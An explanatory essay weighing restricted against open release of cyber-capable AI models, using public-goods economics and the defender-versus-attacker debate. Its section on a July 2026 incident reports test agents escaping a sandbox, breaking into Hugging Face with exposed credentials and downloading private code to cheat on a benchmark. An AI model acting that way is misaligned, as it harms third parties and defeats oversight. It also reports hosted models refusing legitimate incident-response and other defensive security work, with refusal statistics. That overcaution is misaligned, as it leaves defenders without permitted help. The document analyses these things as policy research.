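# Restricting or openly releasing capable AI models: defenders, attackers and the public-good argument

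## What restricting a model and releasing it openly mean

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, must decide who may use each new model and on what terms. The decision is hardest when the model has a dual-use capability, one that can be used both to protect and to harm. Suppose a company's newest model can find an unnoticed flaw in a large program and write code that uses the flaw to break in. The program's maintainers would want the model immediately so that they could repair the flaw, and attackers would want it just as much. The company can keep the model to itself, give access to people it trusts, offer it to the public under restrictions, or publish it for anyone to download.

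Anthropic faced this choice in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which by the company's own account had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. It limited public access, as Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) recount in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*. Critics of such limits say that they mostly hurt defenders, meaning everyone who protects computer systems, and that good models in defenders' hands are a global public good. Supporters of the limits answer that attackers get the same models, and that a developer can never take back a published model.

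A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can abuse. An exploit is a working means of abusing it, often a short program. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw, and it only helps once the people who run the software install it. Incident response is the work of finding out what an intruder did, shutting them out and restoring the systems after a break-in.

### Who holds the weights

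An AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. The weights determine the model's output for a given input, and training sets them using a great many examples, according to NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. Running the model also requires its architecture, which is code specifying how the numbers fit together, and inference code, which feeds in a request and computes the answer. Outsiders can easily write the inference code themselves, as Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) note in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. The weights are the expensive part. At the time, the computing needed to train a frontier model cost $10 million to $100 million, yet the resulting file was usually smaller than 256 gigabytes. When Meta tried to share the weights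 of its LLaMA model only with researchers it had individually approved, somebody leaked them within about a week.

A hosted model stays on its developer's servers. Users send requests through a website or an API (an interface through which one program calls another) and get back only the answers. The developer can therefore monitor requests, refuse some of them, suspend users who break the rules, and withdraw the model or one of its abilities if it turns out to be dangerous. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes how OpenAI ran its GPT-3 models this way. The company allowed some uses, such as extracting keywords from a passage, and banned others, such as spam. It judged sensitive uses case by case and could change the rules later.

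An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Once copies spread, no single party, including the developer, can control them. NTIA gives the example of the French company Mistral AI, which released one model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no one party could control it. Users can also remove safeguards, the measures that make a model refuse harmful requests or that block those requests. Seger and colleagues report that a user could remove the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting a single line of code. Removing refusals that were trained into the weights takes more work. The user has to fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on data they choose. Seger and colleagues put the knowledge required at about the level of a graduate course in machine learning. If the developer later releases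 a safer version, users don't have to switch to it, and malicious users have good reason to keep the old one.

Some users have good reasons to want this absence of oversight. NTIA mentions healthcare and finance, where firms can run an open-weight model on their own machines without showing their data to its developer. A team investigating a break-in may also want to keep its logs from the developer.

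The difference between restricted and openly released models is also a little smaller than it sounds. Users of hosted models find "jailbreaks", phrasings that get past the safeguards, and some hosted services allow fine-tuning too. Openly released weights, meanwhile, can be hard to use. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes release, whether a component is available, from access, whether people have the computers and skill to use it. The largest open-weight models mostly need commercial data centres, and NTIA observes that legal takedown requests are more effective there than on personal laptops. Someone still has to find the copy before requesting its removal.

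### From internal use to open weights

There are many options between keeping a model secret and publishing it. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguished six levels of release, from fully closed to fully open. Five positions matter most in the dispute over security.

| Option | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Its own staff | Everything |
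| Managed access | Users whom it has vetted, sometimes with fewer safeguards | Monitor, refuse, suspend, withdraw |
| General hosted access with safeguards | Anyone who signs up | Monitor, refuse, suspend, withdraw |
| Open weights with safeguards | Anyone with the hardware | Publish advice and new versions; the safeguards last until a user strips them |
| Open weights with few safeguards | Anyone with the hardware | Publish advice and new versions |

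Managed access covers different practices. In the spring of 2026, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Anthropic limited access to a small group, while OpenAI gave qualifying defenders tiered access to a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber and argued for wider distribution. Giving a vetted group the model's weights is riskier than hosting the model for them. Solaiman calls such gating unreliable as a technical mechanism, because researchers share things with colleagues and the developer cannot see it, but she still considers it a barrier.

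*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) separates the last two rows of the table even though users can strip safeguards, and the reason is sound. A capable group will remove the default safeguards, but these can still put off a casual abuser who would have to learn how to remove them. The safeguards also hinder legitimate users.

A developer can open up access to a model in steps, called staged release, or give it to selected defenders for a while before everyone else, called a defender-first window. Both plans depend on the weights not leaking in the meantime. Stability AI began by hosting Stable Diffusion in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

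### Three things people mean by "restricting"

People use the word "restrict" for three different measures, which causes much confusion. A developer can limit who gets a model, limit what the model will do for those who have it, or avoid giving it the dangerous ability in training. Shevlane gives the example of a language model that its developer does not want people to use for medical diagnosis. The developer could vet users and turn away anyone who plans to diagnose patients, or it could remove medical text from the training data. It could also leave the knowledge in and have the model refuse medical questions.

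Once a model's weights are public, the developer can no longer vet users, and refusals last only until someone removes them. Leaving an ability out of the model gives the most lasting protection, because a user who wants it has to assemble the right data and pay for the training, which Seger and colleagues judge harder than removing a filter. It is also the bluntest measure, because defenders go without the ability too, and developers have often been unable to leave out only the harmful part. OpenAI at first published only small versions of GPT-2, which were worse at everything, not only at writing fake news. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive output, so they published it without the last piece of code needed to produce text, but users could find substitutes online. Shevlane concludes that for "how to" knowledge there is no point at which a recipient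 knows enough to do good but too little to do harm.

The distinction also helps separate different kinds of complaint. A security researcher who cannot get an account is complaining about vetting, and a model that refuses fewer requests will not help her. A researcher who has an account, but whose hosted model refuses to analyse malware, needs different safeguards and may not need the weights.

### Open weights, open source, open stewardship

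Newspapers and companies often call open-weight models "open source". In software, that phrase has had a fixed meaning since 1998. A licence must meet ten criteria, including free access to the source code and no discrimination between users or fields of use. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition, objected when Meta called its Llama 2 model open source. The Llama 2 licence barred companies with more than 700 million monthly users and forbade training other language models on the model's outputs.

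Licences account for less of the difference than training data and training code do, and most open-weight developers withhold at least the data. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* argues that without the data outsiders cannot properly test, reproduce or challenge a developer's work. In *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, Michael Frank of the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, replies that this matters little in practice because most users get what they want (low cost, local deployment, the freedom to customise) from the weights alone. Frank's broad definition is good enough for discussing misuse, since attackers can use working weights without the training data or code. But Stanford HAI's argument is stronger on whether openness lets the public check a model.

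Open stewardship means publishing capable models while taking responsibility for testing them beforehand, releasing them in stages, warning people whom a release may expose, and maintaining the models afterwards. The phrase has no settled usage. Dosemagen, in *When participation becomes raw material*, applies it to the care of community data that ends up in AI training. *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (2026) borrows "stewardship" from land trusts to describe software projects in which the public may use and watch over the code but a fixed group decides what goes into it. In AI policy, the closest proposal is probably the one in *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which would tie the degree of openness to a risk assessment. Unlike a land trust, which keeps control of its land indefinitely, a developer gives up control of a model's weights when it publishes them, so nearly all of the stewardship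 that can prevent harm has to happen before then.

### Defenders and attackers

"Defenders" covers people with little in common. Saxe's essay in favour of openness, *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, lists engineers of every rank in corporate security departments, open source enthusiasts, visitors to the hacker conference DEF CON, and graduate students and professors. For access, the difference that matters is how well resourced they are. A bank or a large software company can pay for a model, pass a vetting process and assign staff to act on what the model finds, while a volunteer who maintains widely used free software in the evenings may be unable to do any of these.

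Attackers divide in a similar way. Sophisticated attackers are states and well-funded groups that can get a substitute, meaning another model or method with roughly the capability a developer is withholding. According to Commey, they can steal weights, train their own model on a hosted model's answers, buy access through intermediaries, or use a comparable foreign release. Opportunistic attackers have few resources and act mainly when a capable tool is cheap and easy to get, so their number depends on the release decision.

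Real attackers do not always fit these categories. OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) divides attackers into three tiers, placing people with moderate programming skill who are willing to build malicious products between amateurs and state-backed groups. The middle tier matters because one competent programmer who wraps a model in a simple interface can equip many people who could never have set it up themselves.

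### The debate up to 2024

Security researchers were arguing about how to publish vulnerabilities long before language models existed. Advocates of full disclosure published them, along with attack tools, to force companies to act. Software vendors preferred responsible disclosure, in which the finder tells the affected company privately, allows time for a patch and then publishes.

The AI version of the argument took shape with GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, citing the risk of fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, came out nine months after the first. OpenAI's monitors found talk of misuse in public forums but no direct misuse, and most of the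 people discussing it lacked the skill to carry it out. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that the monitors could not see what states were doing. Meanwhile, students at Brown University had built and published a similar model, partly to show that it was feasible. As with GPT-2, observers can still miss the most capable attackers, and withholding a model still works only as long as nobody else can produce the same thing.

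Shevlane's 2022 chapter shifted attention from publishing models to offering them as a service. Under structured access, people use a model through an interface that its developer controls, without holding enough of it to build a modified version. Shevlane addressed the objection that this concentrates power in a few companies. He answered that free downloads let people use a technology but give them no say over how others use it, and that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access instead of the companies. However, the companies remain in charge until somebody creates such a body.

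Seger and colleagues went further in 2023 and recommended that developers not open-source some highly capable models, "at least not initially". They acknowledged that open-sourcing had so far brought large net benefits for most software and AI development. They also accepted that existing models had arguably not reached the threshold for the most extreme risks, but they were concerned about the models soon to come.

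The US government was more permissive. In a July 2024 report that drew on 332 public comments, NTIA weighed marginal risk (the harm that published weights add to what other technology already makes possible) and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government monitor, among other things, how far open models lag behind closed ones. The agency acknowledged that if the government waits, proof that a restriction is warranted might arrive only after someone has released the model.

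By 2026 there was much less time to wait. Happe and colleagues report that a hosted model had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and a Lawfare article judged that downloadable models had become "extremely useful in orchestrating various offensive cybersecurity tasks".

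## Whether a capable model is a global public good

People who call good models in defenders' hands a global public good are using a term from economics, where it has an exact meaning and does not imply praise.

### The economic definition

The American economist Paul Samuelson published the modern theory of public goods in 1954. He described a "collective consumption good", which people enjoy in common and which one person can use without leaving less for anybody else. Economists now call this feature non-rivalry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the examples of a grain of rice, which is rival because only one person can eat it, and a Bruckner symphony, which is non-rival because any number of people can hear it. Public goods are also non-excludable, meaning that nobody can keep others from using them. Someone who pays for a streetlight, for example, cannot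 stop the neighbours from walking home by it. In *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, Desmarais-Tremblay found that Richard Musgrave was the first to define public goods by both features, in 1969, although textbooks cite Samuelson for the whole definition.

These two features define four kinds of goods. Bread is a private good, both rival and excludable. Fish in the open sea are rival, but it is hard to stop people from catching them. A film in a half-empty cinema is a club good, because another viewer doesn't spoil it for the others but the cinema can turn away anyone without a ticket. National defence is a public good, because it protects everyone in the country, including people who paid nothing towards it.

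Samuelson asked how much of a public good a society should produce. Each loaf of bread goes to one buyer, so baking another is worthwhile if that buyer values it at more than it costs. With a public good everybody benefits from the same unit, so one has to add up all the benefits before comparing them with the cost. Supply is efficient at the point where

$$MB_1 + MB_2 + \cdots + MB_n = MC$$

Here $MB_i$ is what user $i$ gains from a little more of the good, and $MC$ is the cost of producing that little more. Hammond explains in *The Economist as Social Physician* that Samuelson himself added up marginal rates of substitution. A marginal rate of substitution is the amount of a private good that a person would give up for a little more of the public one. Some projects either happen or don't, such as building a radio station or training one particular model. For these, the rule is simply that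 the most all users together would pay must exceed the total cost.

Markets often fail to produce such things even when the rule favours doing so. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Bob and Sally each value a radio station at 100, and it costs 150. If they split the cost, each gains 25. But Bob gains 100 if Sally pays alone and loses 50 if he pays alone, so he does better by not contributing, whatever she does. Sally reasons the same way, so nobody builds the station, a problem economists call free riding.

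For an AI model, the $MC$ in Samuelson's condition would be the cost of more or better training, which is far above zero. It is easily confused with the cost of letting one more person copy a finished model, which is close to zero. *Pure and Impure Public Goods* draws the usual conclusion about goods that can be shared at almost no cost, which is that excluding anyone is inefficient once the good exists. I suspect most people mean this when they call an AI model a public good. A security team that cannot use an existing model loses something, and nobody saves anything by excluding it. This reasoning holds only as long as an additional user does not harm anyone else, so it does not apply to attackers.

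Being good for the public does not make something a public good. Bread is good for the public but is a private good. People often call roads public goods because they bring wide benefits, although a toll booth can keep drivers off them. A public good can also be bad for some of the people who get it, as a playground may be for the neighbours, and they cannot opt out. An organisation that never wanted a model published has to live with the consequences along with everyone else.

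### Five candidates for the label

Fire protection in one district is a local public good, and an army is a national one. In *Global Public Goods* (1999), Inge Kaul, Isabelle Grunberg and Marc Stern define a global public good as one whose benefits reach across countries, groups of people and generations. A stable climate is the standard example.

Whether AI passes depends on which thing one is classifying. A defender who uses a model to secure a program relies on several.

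| Candidate | Rival? | Excludable? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Only when the servers are full | Yes | Club good |
| Published weights | No | Not after publication | Close to a pure public good |
| Computing power to run them | Yes | Yes | Private good |
| Knowledge of a flaw | No | While it stays secret | Club good, then public |
| Repaired software | No | Only where the vendor charges for repairs | Usually a public good |

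A hosted model can serve many people at once, but its developer can refuse a customer or a whole country, and future users lose it when the developer retires it. Because the developer has this control, a hosted model is not a global public good.

Published weights fit the definition of a global public good much better. A copy in Brazil takes nothing from a copy in Norway, and both will still work after the developer has closed. The weights become a public good only when the developer decides to publish them, since it can exclude everyone until then, though a leak can have the same effect. They benefit future generations less than a stable climate does, because defenders will have little use for an old model once attackers have a better one.

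The computers that run a model, however, are both rival and excludable, because a chip that is processing one hospital's request cannot process another's, and its owner can refuse both. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, classifies computing infrastructure, research funding and specialised talent this way. The paper adds that US moves in January 2025 to restrict the transfer of AI technology abroad could divide the world into AI "haves" and "have-nots".

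Knowledge of a software flaw is non-rival, because one person's knowing about it doesn't reduce what anyone else knows. But attackers and defenders have conflicting uses for it. Once the maintainers have repaired the flaw and users have installed the patch, the knowledge is worth very little to an attacker. Responsible disclosure treats the knowledge as a club good, shared among very few people until a patch is ready. Full disclosure makes it a public good immediately, available to attackers as well as defenders.

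Repaired software comes closest to what people mean by a global public good. Anyone in any country can install the repaired version of a free program, and later versions include the repair. People whose medical records it protects benefit even if they have never heard of it. An attacker who downloads it gets the same safer program as everyone else. But a vendor can still exclude people by giving repairs only to paying customers, and an organisation that never installs them gets little benefit.

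The defenders' argument is strongest when the public good is safer software and the model is one of the things needed to produce it. Applied to the model itself, the slogan contradicts itself, because a model kept in defenders' hands is a club good, and attackers would also have access to a public good. Supporting either arrangement requires an argument about how much repair each would bring and what its drawbacks would be.

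### Impure and quasi-public goods

Economists rarely call AI models pure public goods. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) calls frontier models "impure public goods" or club goods, because their weights are "inert" without computing power and energy that somebody has to buy. The paper compares them to a library whose books are free, but whose catalogue has grown so large that nobody can find a book without hiring a guide. The books are still public goods, but only people who can pay the guide get the knowledge in them.

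Publishing weights may do little to help the defenders with the least money. Tan and colleagues want public bodies to pay for running and adapting open models as well as training them, and to answer to the public for how they do it.

One could dispute this classification using the philosopher Angela Kallhoff's definition of a public good, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets beside the standard one. Her definition allows for practical obstacles. A ship's captain needs a boat to benefit from a lighthouse, but the lighthouse is still a public good because nobody has drawn up a list of captains who may use it. By that standard, open weights are a public good even if using them requires a data centre, while managed access is not, because it involves a list of who may use the model. Kallhoff's definition is more useful for asking who has the power to refuse people. I would use the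 impure-goods account to predict which defenders will benefit, since a small clinic without the hardware gets no protection from its right to download the weights.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Private or Public*, prefer the term "quasi-public goods" and try to measure how public each model is. Their index is the average of three scores: how much uncongested capacity the model has, how open it is, and its net effect on people other than its users. The last score weighs benefits $X^+$ against harms $X^-$, misuse included:

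$$\frac{X^+ - X^-}{X^+ + X^-}$$

Using data from 2022 to 2024, the researchers gave Meta's Llama a score of 0.767 and the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen 0.633. The hosted models scored lower, with Claude at 0.537, Gemini at 0.520 and ChatGPT at 0.383. When the researchers varied the weighting, the two open-weight families still ranked highest in over 95% of trials.

These numbers are an unreliable guide to policy. Qwen scored 0.30 on non-rivalry and Claude 0.98, which is backwards, because anyone can copy Qwen's weights without using them up. The researchers estimated rivalry from rate limits and the number of users, which describe the services that run a model better than they describe its weights. Zhang and Zhang also attribute Llama's first place mainly to its effects on others, but Qwen scored slightly higher on that measure (0.60 against 0.55). Llama came first because it scored 1.00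 on non-rivalry.

A deeper problem with averaging is that a model could become far more harmful and still keep its rank by becoming more open. The three hosted models each scored 0.30 for openness. Raising that score to 1.00 would add 0.23 to a model's index, enough to cancel a fall of 0.70 in its net effect on others.

The researchers' own simulation of AI policy supports the same conclusion. Subsidies for open source raised the average index a great deal, but they improved welfare much less than a tax on harmful side effects or a mixture of policies did. The parameters were loosely chosen, so the sizes of these effects mean little. But the simulation does show that, even in a model built by researchers who favour openness, a policy can make AI much more public and still help people less than other policies would.

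### A worked example

An invented case makes the gap between the two easier to see. Suppose a company could train and publish a model for $100 million, and that 50,000 organisations would each save $3,000 in security work by using it. The total gain is $150 million, so the project is worth $50 million more than it costs. Yet no organisation will spend $100 million to save $3,000. If all of them paid $2,000, each would be $1,000 better off, but each would do better still by letting the others pay. (Companies do publish models, for commercial reasons that come up later with the question of who pays for upkeep.)

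Now add the attackers, whom nobody can exclude from published weights. If they cause additional harm of $H$ million dollars, the net value in millions is

$$150 - 100 - H = 50 - H$$

Once the harm exceeds the $50 million surplus, the release does more harm than good. Harm reaches that level if 500 attackers, one for every hundred organisations that benefit, each do $100,000 of damage that they could not have done without the release. At $60 million of harm, the world is $10 million worse off, even though the weights are still non-rival and non-excludable.

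The $50 million threshold applies to the whole project, including training. A company that has already trained the model has already spent the $100 million. If nobody would otherwise use the model, publishing it is worthwhile as long as the harm stays below $150 million. But if the company could instead offer a hosted service that would save the same organisations $120 million, publishing adds only $30 million of benefit, and $30 million of additional harm would cancel it.

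Samuelson's sum includes everybody's gains, even those of attackers, who would pay for the weights too. According to Hammond, Samuelson put an "ethical observer" into the theory to judge whose welfare matters and how much, and held that economists had no scientific way of deriving that judgement. I think it is obviously right to leave an extortionist's profits out of the total, but that is a moral decision.

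Classifying a model as a public good gives a reason to expect that markets will spend too little on a useful open model. It does not settle whether anyone should publish a particular model, which depends on how much defenders gain from it and how much extra harm attackers do with it.

### Whose effort decides how safe everyone is

If the public good is security, it also matters how people's efforts combine to produce it. Economists had usually assumed that contributions add up. Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that sometimes only the smallest contribution counts, as with a chain that breaks at its weakest link, and sometimes only the largest. Varian applied these three cases to the reliability of computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding*.

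Suppose three organisations' protection efforts rate 8, 6 and 2 on an invented scale. A developer can help either the strongest or the weakest improve by two points.

| What decides the level of protection | At the start | Strongest rises to 10 | Weakest rises to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort (the sum) | 16 | 18 | 18 |
| Weakest link (the minimum) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Best effort (the maximum) | 8 | 10 | 8 |

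Finding a particular flaw depends mostly on the best single effort, because one good researcher with one good model can find it, and finding it again adds nothing. This favours managed access, since a few excellent teams could do most of the searching. Free riding is common in such cases. In theory, the group member who values the result most does the work while the others wait for it. That may be acceptable for a flaw in a program that everybody uses, as long as that member is a large company that can afford the search and shares what it finds.

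An open-source library, a collection of free code that many other programs build on, fits total effort better. It contains many flaws, and people who look at different parts of it find different ones. There are also a great many libraries, and a handful of vetted teams will get to the famous ones but may never look at an obscure one that a water utility relies on. Wider access helps here because it lets people search the code they depend on. But the library still has a weakest link, because somebody has to check each proposed repair before it goes in. If only one volunteer does this, more reports will only lengthen the queue.

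Much of a hospital network's security is a weakest-link case. If an intruder can get in through one neglected machine and move on to the others, protecting the rest well does little good. Hospitals have less reason to free ride here, since one that neglects its own machines exposes itself along with its partners. More often, the problem is that the weakest member lacks money or staff, and it may need a technician more than a model. In this simplified case, a better model at the best-run hospital does nothing for the network, and free weights do nothing if the weakest hospital cannot run them. Real networks depend less strictly on their weakest member, because barriers between their parts can stop an intruder from spreading.

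Both sides of the dispute are partly right. People who favour restriction tend to focus on finding flaws, and a few strong teams can find many of them. Supporters of openness rightly argue that society needs the repairs everywhere, but poorly protected organisations lack more than access to a model.

### AI safety as the rival public good

Supporters of restriction can also make a public-good argument. In their version, the global public good is AI safety, meaning protection from accidents, misuse and other harm caused by AI systems, and releasing a dangerous model damages it.

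Blomquist and colleagues argue that a company that makes its model safer pays the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to people outside the company. Countries are in the same position, so each has a reason to wait for others to do the work, and together they do too little. Much of what safety research produces is non-rival knowledge. For example, one laboratory can use a test for dangerous behaviour without making it less useful to another. If the benefits are large enough, a powerful state may provide some safety for its own sake, and other countries gain from it without contributing.

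The researchers do not conclude that developers should keep models closed, and their analysis gives reasons not to draw that conclusion quickly. They warn that safety work and new capabilities are often entangled, so sharing a safety advance can also spread a capability with military uses. A model that finds software flaws is an extreme case of this entanglement. A developer who withholds it may protect the public from attacks but may also withhold the means of preventing them.

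Fewer attacks and safer software are both public goods, and a release can produce more of one and less of the other. Neither the rival claim nor the first can therefore be settled without comparing the amounts. The rival claim does add a benefit missing from the defenders' version, the absence of newly armed attackers, which everybody shares and no single company has enough reason to protect.

### How governments and the UN use the phrase

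In international politics, the term "global public good" is used more broadly than economists would allow. Blomquist and colleagues compare four documents from 2024 and find a different public good in each. The Venice statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, applies the term to safety protocols and ways of verifying them. The Manhattan Declaration, whose signatories include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concerns shared scientific understanding of AI's capabilities and risks. A working report on the website of Shanghai Jiao Tong University applies the term to the ability to govern AI. *Governing AI for Humanity*, by the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, includes all of these and the infrastructure that poorer countries need to develop AI themselves.

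Very little of this concerns the right to download a frontier model. Scientific understanding and safety protocols are non-rival, but the infrastructure in the UN body's version consists largely of machines and trained people, which are rival. The advisory body's use of "public good" makes sense as a statement about fairness or about what governments should pay for, but an economist would call much of what it describes public provision of private goods.

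China's government has called AI itself an "international public good", whereas the Venice statement focuses on safety. As a description, the phrase has the same problems as the five candidates above, because most of what a country needs to use AI is excludable. As a policy aim, it is compatible with different decisions about release, since a government can hold that AI's benefits belong to everyone and still decide model by model which weights its companies may publish.

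The UN also uses the term "digital public goods". Zhang and Zhang summarise the definition in the UN's roadmap for digital cooperation as open-source technologies and content that comply with legal standards. The UN also requires that they do no harm, a condition absent from the economic definition of a public good. Putting a model's weights online under a free licence does not by itself meet that condition. Read strictly, the condition would also rule out many ordinary tools for testing security, because attackers can use them too. A looser reading requires somebody to judge how much harm is too much for a given benefit.

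## The argument that restriction costs defenders most

Opponents of restriction generally accept that attackers will use capable models too. They claim that limits on access take more away from defenders than from attackers. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Defending a system takes the same abilities as attacking it.
2. Safeguards and vetting stop defenders from using those abilities in practice.
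3. The attackers who matter have substitutes.
4. Defenders are more numerous than attackers, control the code under attack and can check it before release.
5. Restriction therefore widens the attackers' lead.

The conclusion compares defenders' losses with attackers' losses, so it can be false even if every premise is partly true. If safeguards make a hospital's security team lose a day's work but also deter a hundred extortionists who had no other tool, the hospital may still be better off.

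### Who makes the argument

Joshua Saxe, who has had a long career in corporate security, makes the fullest version of this argument. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues that defenders also have far more computing power than attackers, and a stronger motive to adopt AI quickly because they are already losing. He says a skilled, well-funded team can break into any organisation it wants by traditional means, so it has less to gain from a better model. In his essay against the limits on Mythos, he bases this on penetration tests, in which a company has people try to break in. The testers succeeded alarmingly often at the companies where he worked. He hopes each human engineer might eventually work with a hundred AI agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools) to find and repair flaws.

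Jaya Baloo, chief operating officer and head of information security at the security company Aisle, puts more weight on money and staff. In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, she says policymakers wrongly assume that attackers and defenders start roughly equal, when defenders are always short of time, people and tools. She wants policymakers to ask whether the total benefit to defence outweighs the advantage to attackers. US officials consider a similar question when they decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for government use.

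The consultant Brian Williamson made a version of this argument in the online journal of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). He expects restrictions to delay determined hackers at best, and at worst to leave defenders at a disadvantage.

The argument also appears in an industry statement dated 24 July 2026, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), signed by 25 organisations including Meta, Microsoft, IBM and the model-hosting company Hugging Face. The signatories argue that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use, and they admit that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them. Two paragraphs cover security, and most of the rest concerns cost, competition and customers' control over their data. An enlarged copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 200 organisations, including Google,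 Amazon, OpenAI and security companies such as Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler, but not Anthropic or Aisle. Google and OpenAI offer their own most capable models only as hosted services, so signing evidently did not commit a company to publishing its best weights.

Nearly all of these people and companies have a commercial interest. NVIDIA sells the chips that open models run on, Hugging Face depends on people sharing such models, and Aisle can build its products on both frontier and open-weight models. Williamson's clients have included telecoms and technology companies, though CEPA notes that the opinions are his alone. These interests don't refute any of the argument's premises, but they are a reason to look for independent figures, especially on how much refusals disrupt defenders' work, where the argument relies heavily on companies' own accounts.

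### How much ability the two sides share

Attack and defence overlap in the search for unknown flaws. To judge how serious a flaw is, a defender may have to work out how someone would exploit it, and Baloo adds that reviewing code and hunting for intruders use the same skills.

Much of defence is more ordinary. Saxe's own list of the neglected problems that let attackers into most networks includes exposed administration pages, logins without two-factor authentication, outdated software with known flaws, and accounts with too many permissions. Fixing these takes labour and some care, but little skill at attacking. A model with strict safeguards could do much of this work, as long as the safeguards don't mistake it for an attack.

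### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release, on ExploitGym, which measures how well agents can find and exploit flaws in software. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and switched off the classifiers that block dangerous requests in its public products.

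The agents worked in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where they could reach only an internal service that supplied software packages. From 8 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, they used a previously unknown flaw in that service to get onto the internet. Many had tasks that may have been impossible. No model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board came from that group. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions. They used login credentials they found exposed online, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run code on 41 of the production workers that process its datasets and to download four private code repositories. In a timeline quoted by Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face describes the entire intrusion as an attempt to cheat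 on the test.

Hugging Face detected the break-in with the help of an AI system that sorts its security alerts. Its responders then had to work through a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct what happened and when, find out which credentials the intruder had touched, and separate actual damage from decoys.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) recounts that the company's team first tried frontier models behind commercial APIs. The analysis required submitting real attack commands and other malicious material, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own infrastructure, which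 kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, inside the company. The analysis took hours instead of the days that Hugging Face says such work usually takes.

Hugging Face published its account on 16 July without knowing whose agents these were. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when credentials it had found matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced. The next day OpenAI (2026) announced that it had admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme for vetted defenders, too late to help with the work that the hosted models had refused.

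### What the case supports

The intrusion is good evidence for one part of the argument. Safeguards on some of the most capable hosted models could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker, even though the responders only wanted to establish what an intruder had already done. The evidence for the refusals is Hugging Face's own account, which Schmalbach points out is not an independent audit, but OpenAI's report confirms the course of the intrusion.

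People have drawn much more from the case than it can support. The days saved are relative to the usual way of doing the work, so they show the value of having a capable model. A hosted model that agreed to help might have been just as fast, and the disclosure gives no figure for the time lost to refusals. Williamson's article for CEPA credits the Chinese model, GLM-5.2, with "defusing the danger", but the model analysed a log, while Hugging Face's staff closed the flaws, replaced the credentials and rebuilt the affected machines.

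The case also provides little evidence about whether attackers have substitutes. Hugging Face at first suspected a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one, but the model mainly responsible was an internal one that outside attackers could not get.

The attacking agents had reduced safeguards, too. This was not yet public when *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reported that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, had concluded there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle. OpenAI revealed the next day that the agents were its own and had been running with fewer protections. In OpenAI's later experiments, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during the test could drop more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. Those results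 concern a model that strays from its task, so they do not show how well the same measures would stop a person who set out to misuse it.

Hugging Face cautioned that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". But its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that responders in a live incident cannot have tools that flag their accounts or refuse to examine malicious files.

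### How often safeguards refuse security work

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, tried to measure how common such refusals are. They used 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US contest in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The researchers tested three models from 2024 and counted 12.2% of the answers as refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. The rates varied much more by task:

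| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making settings safer) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

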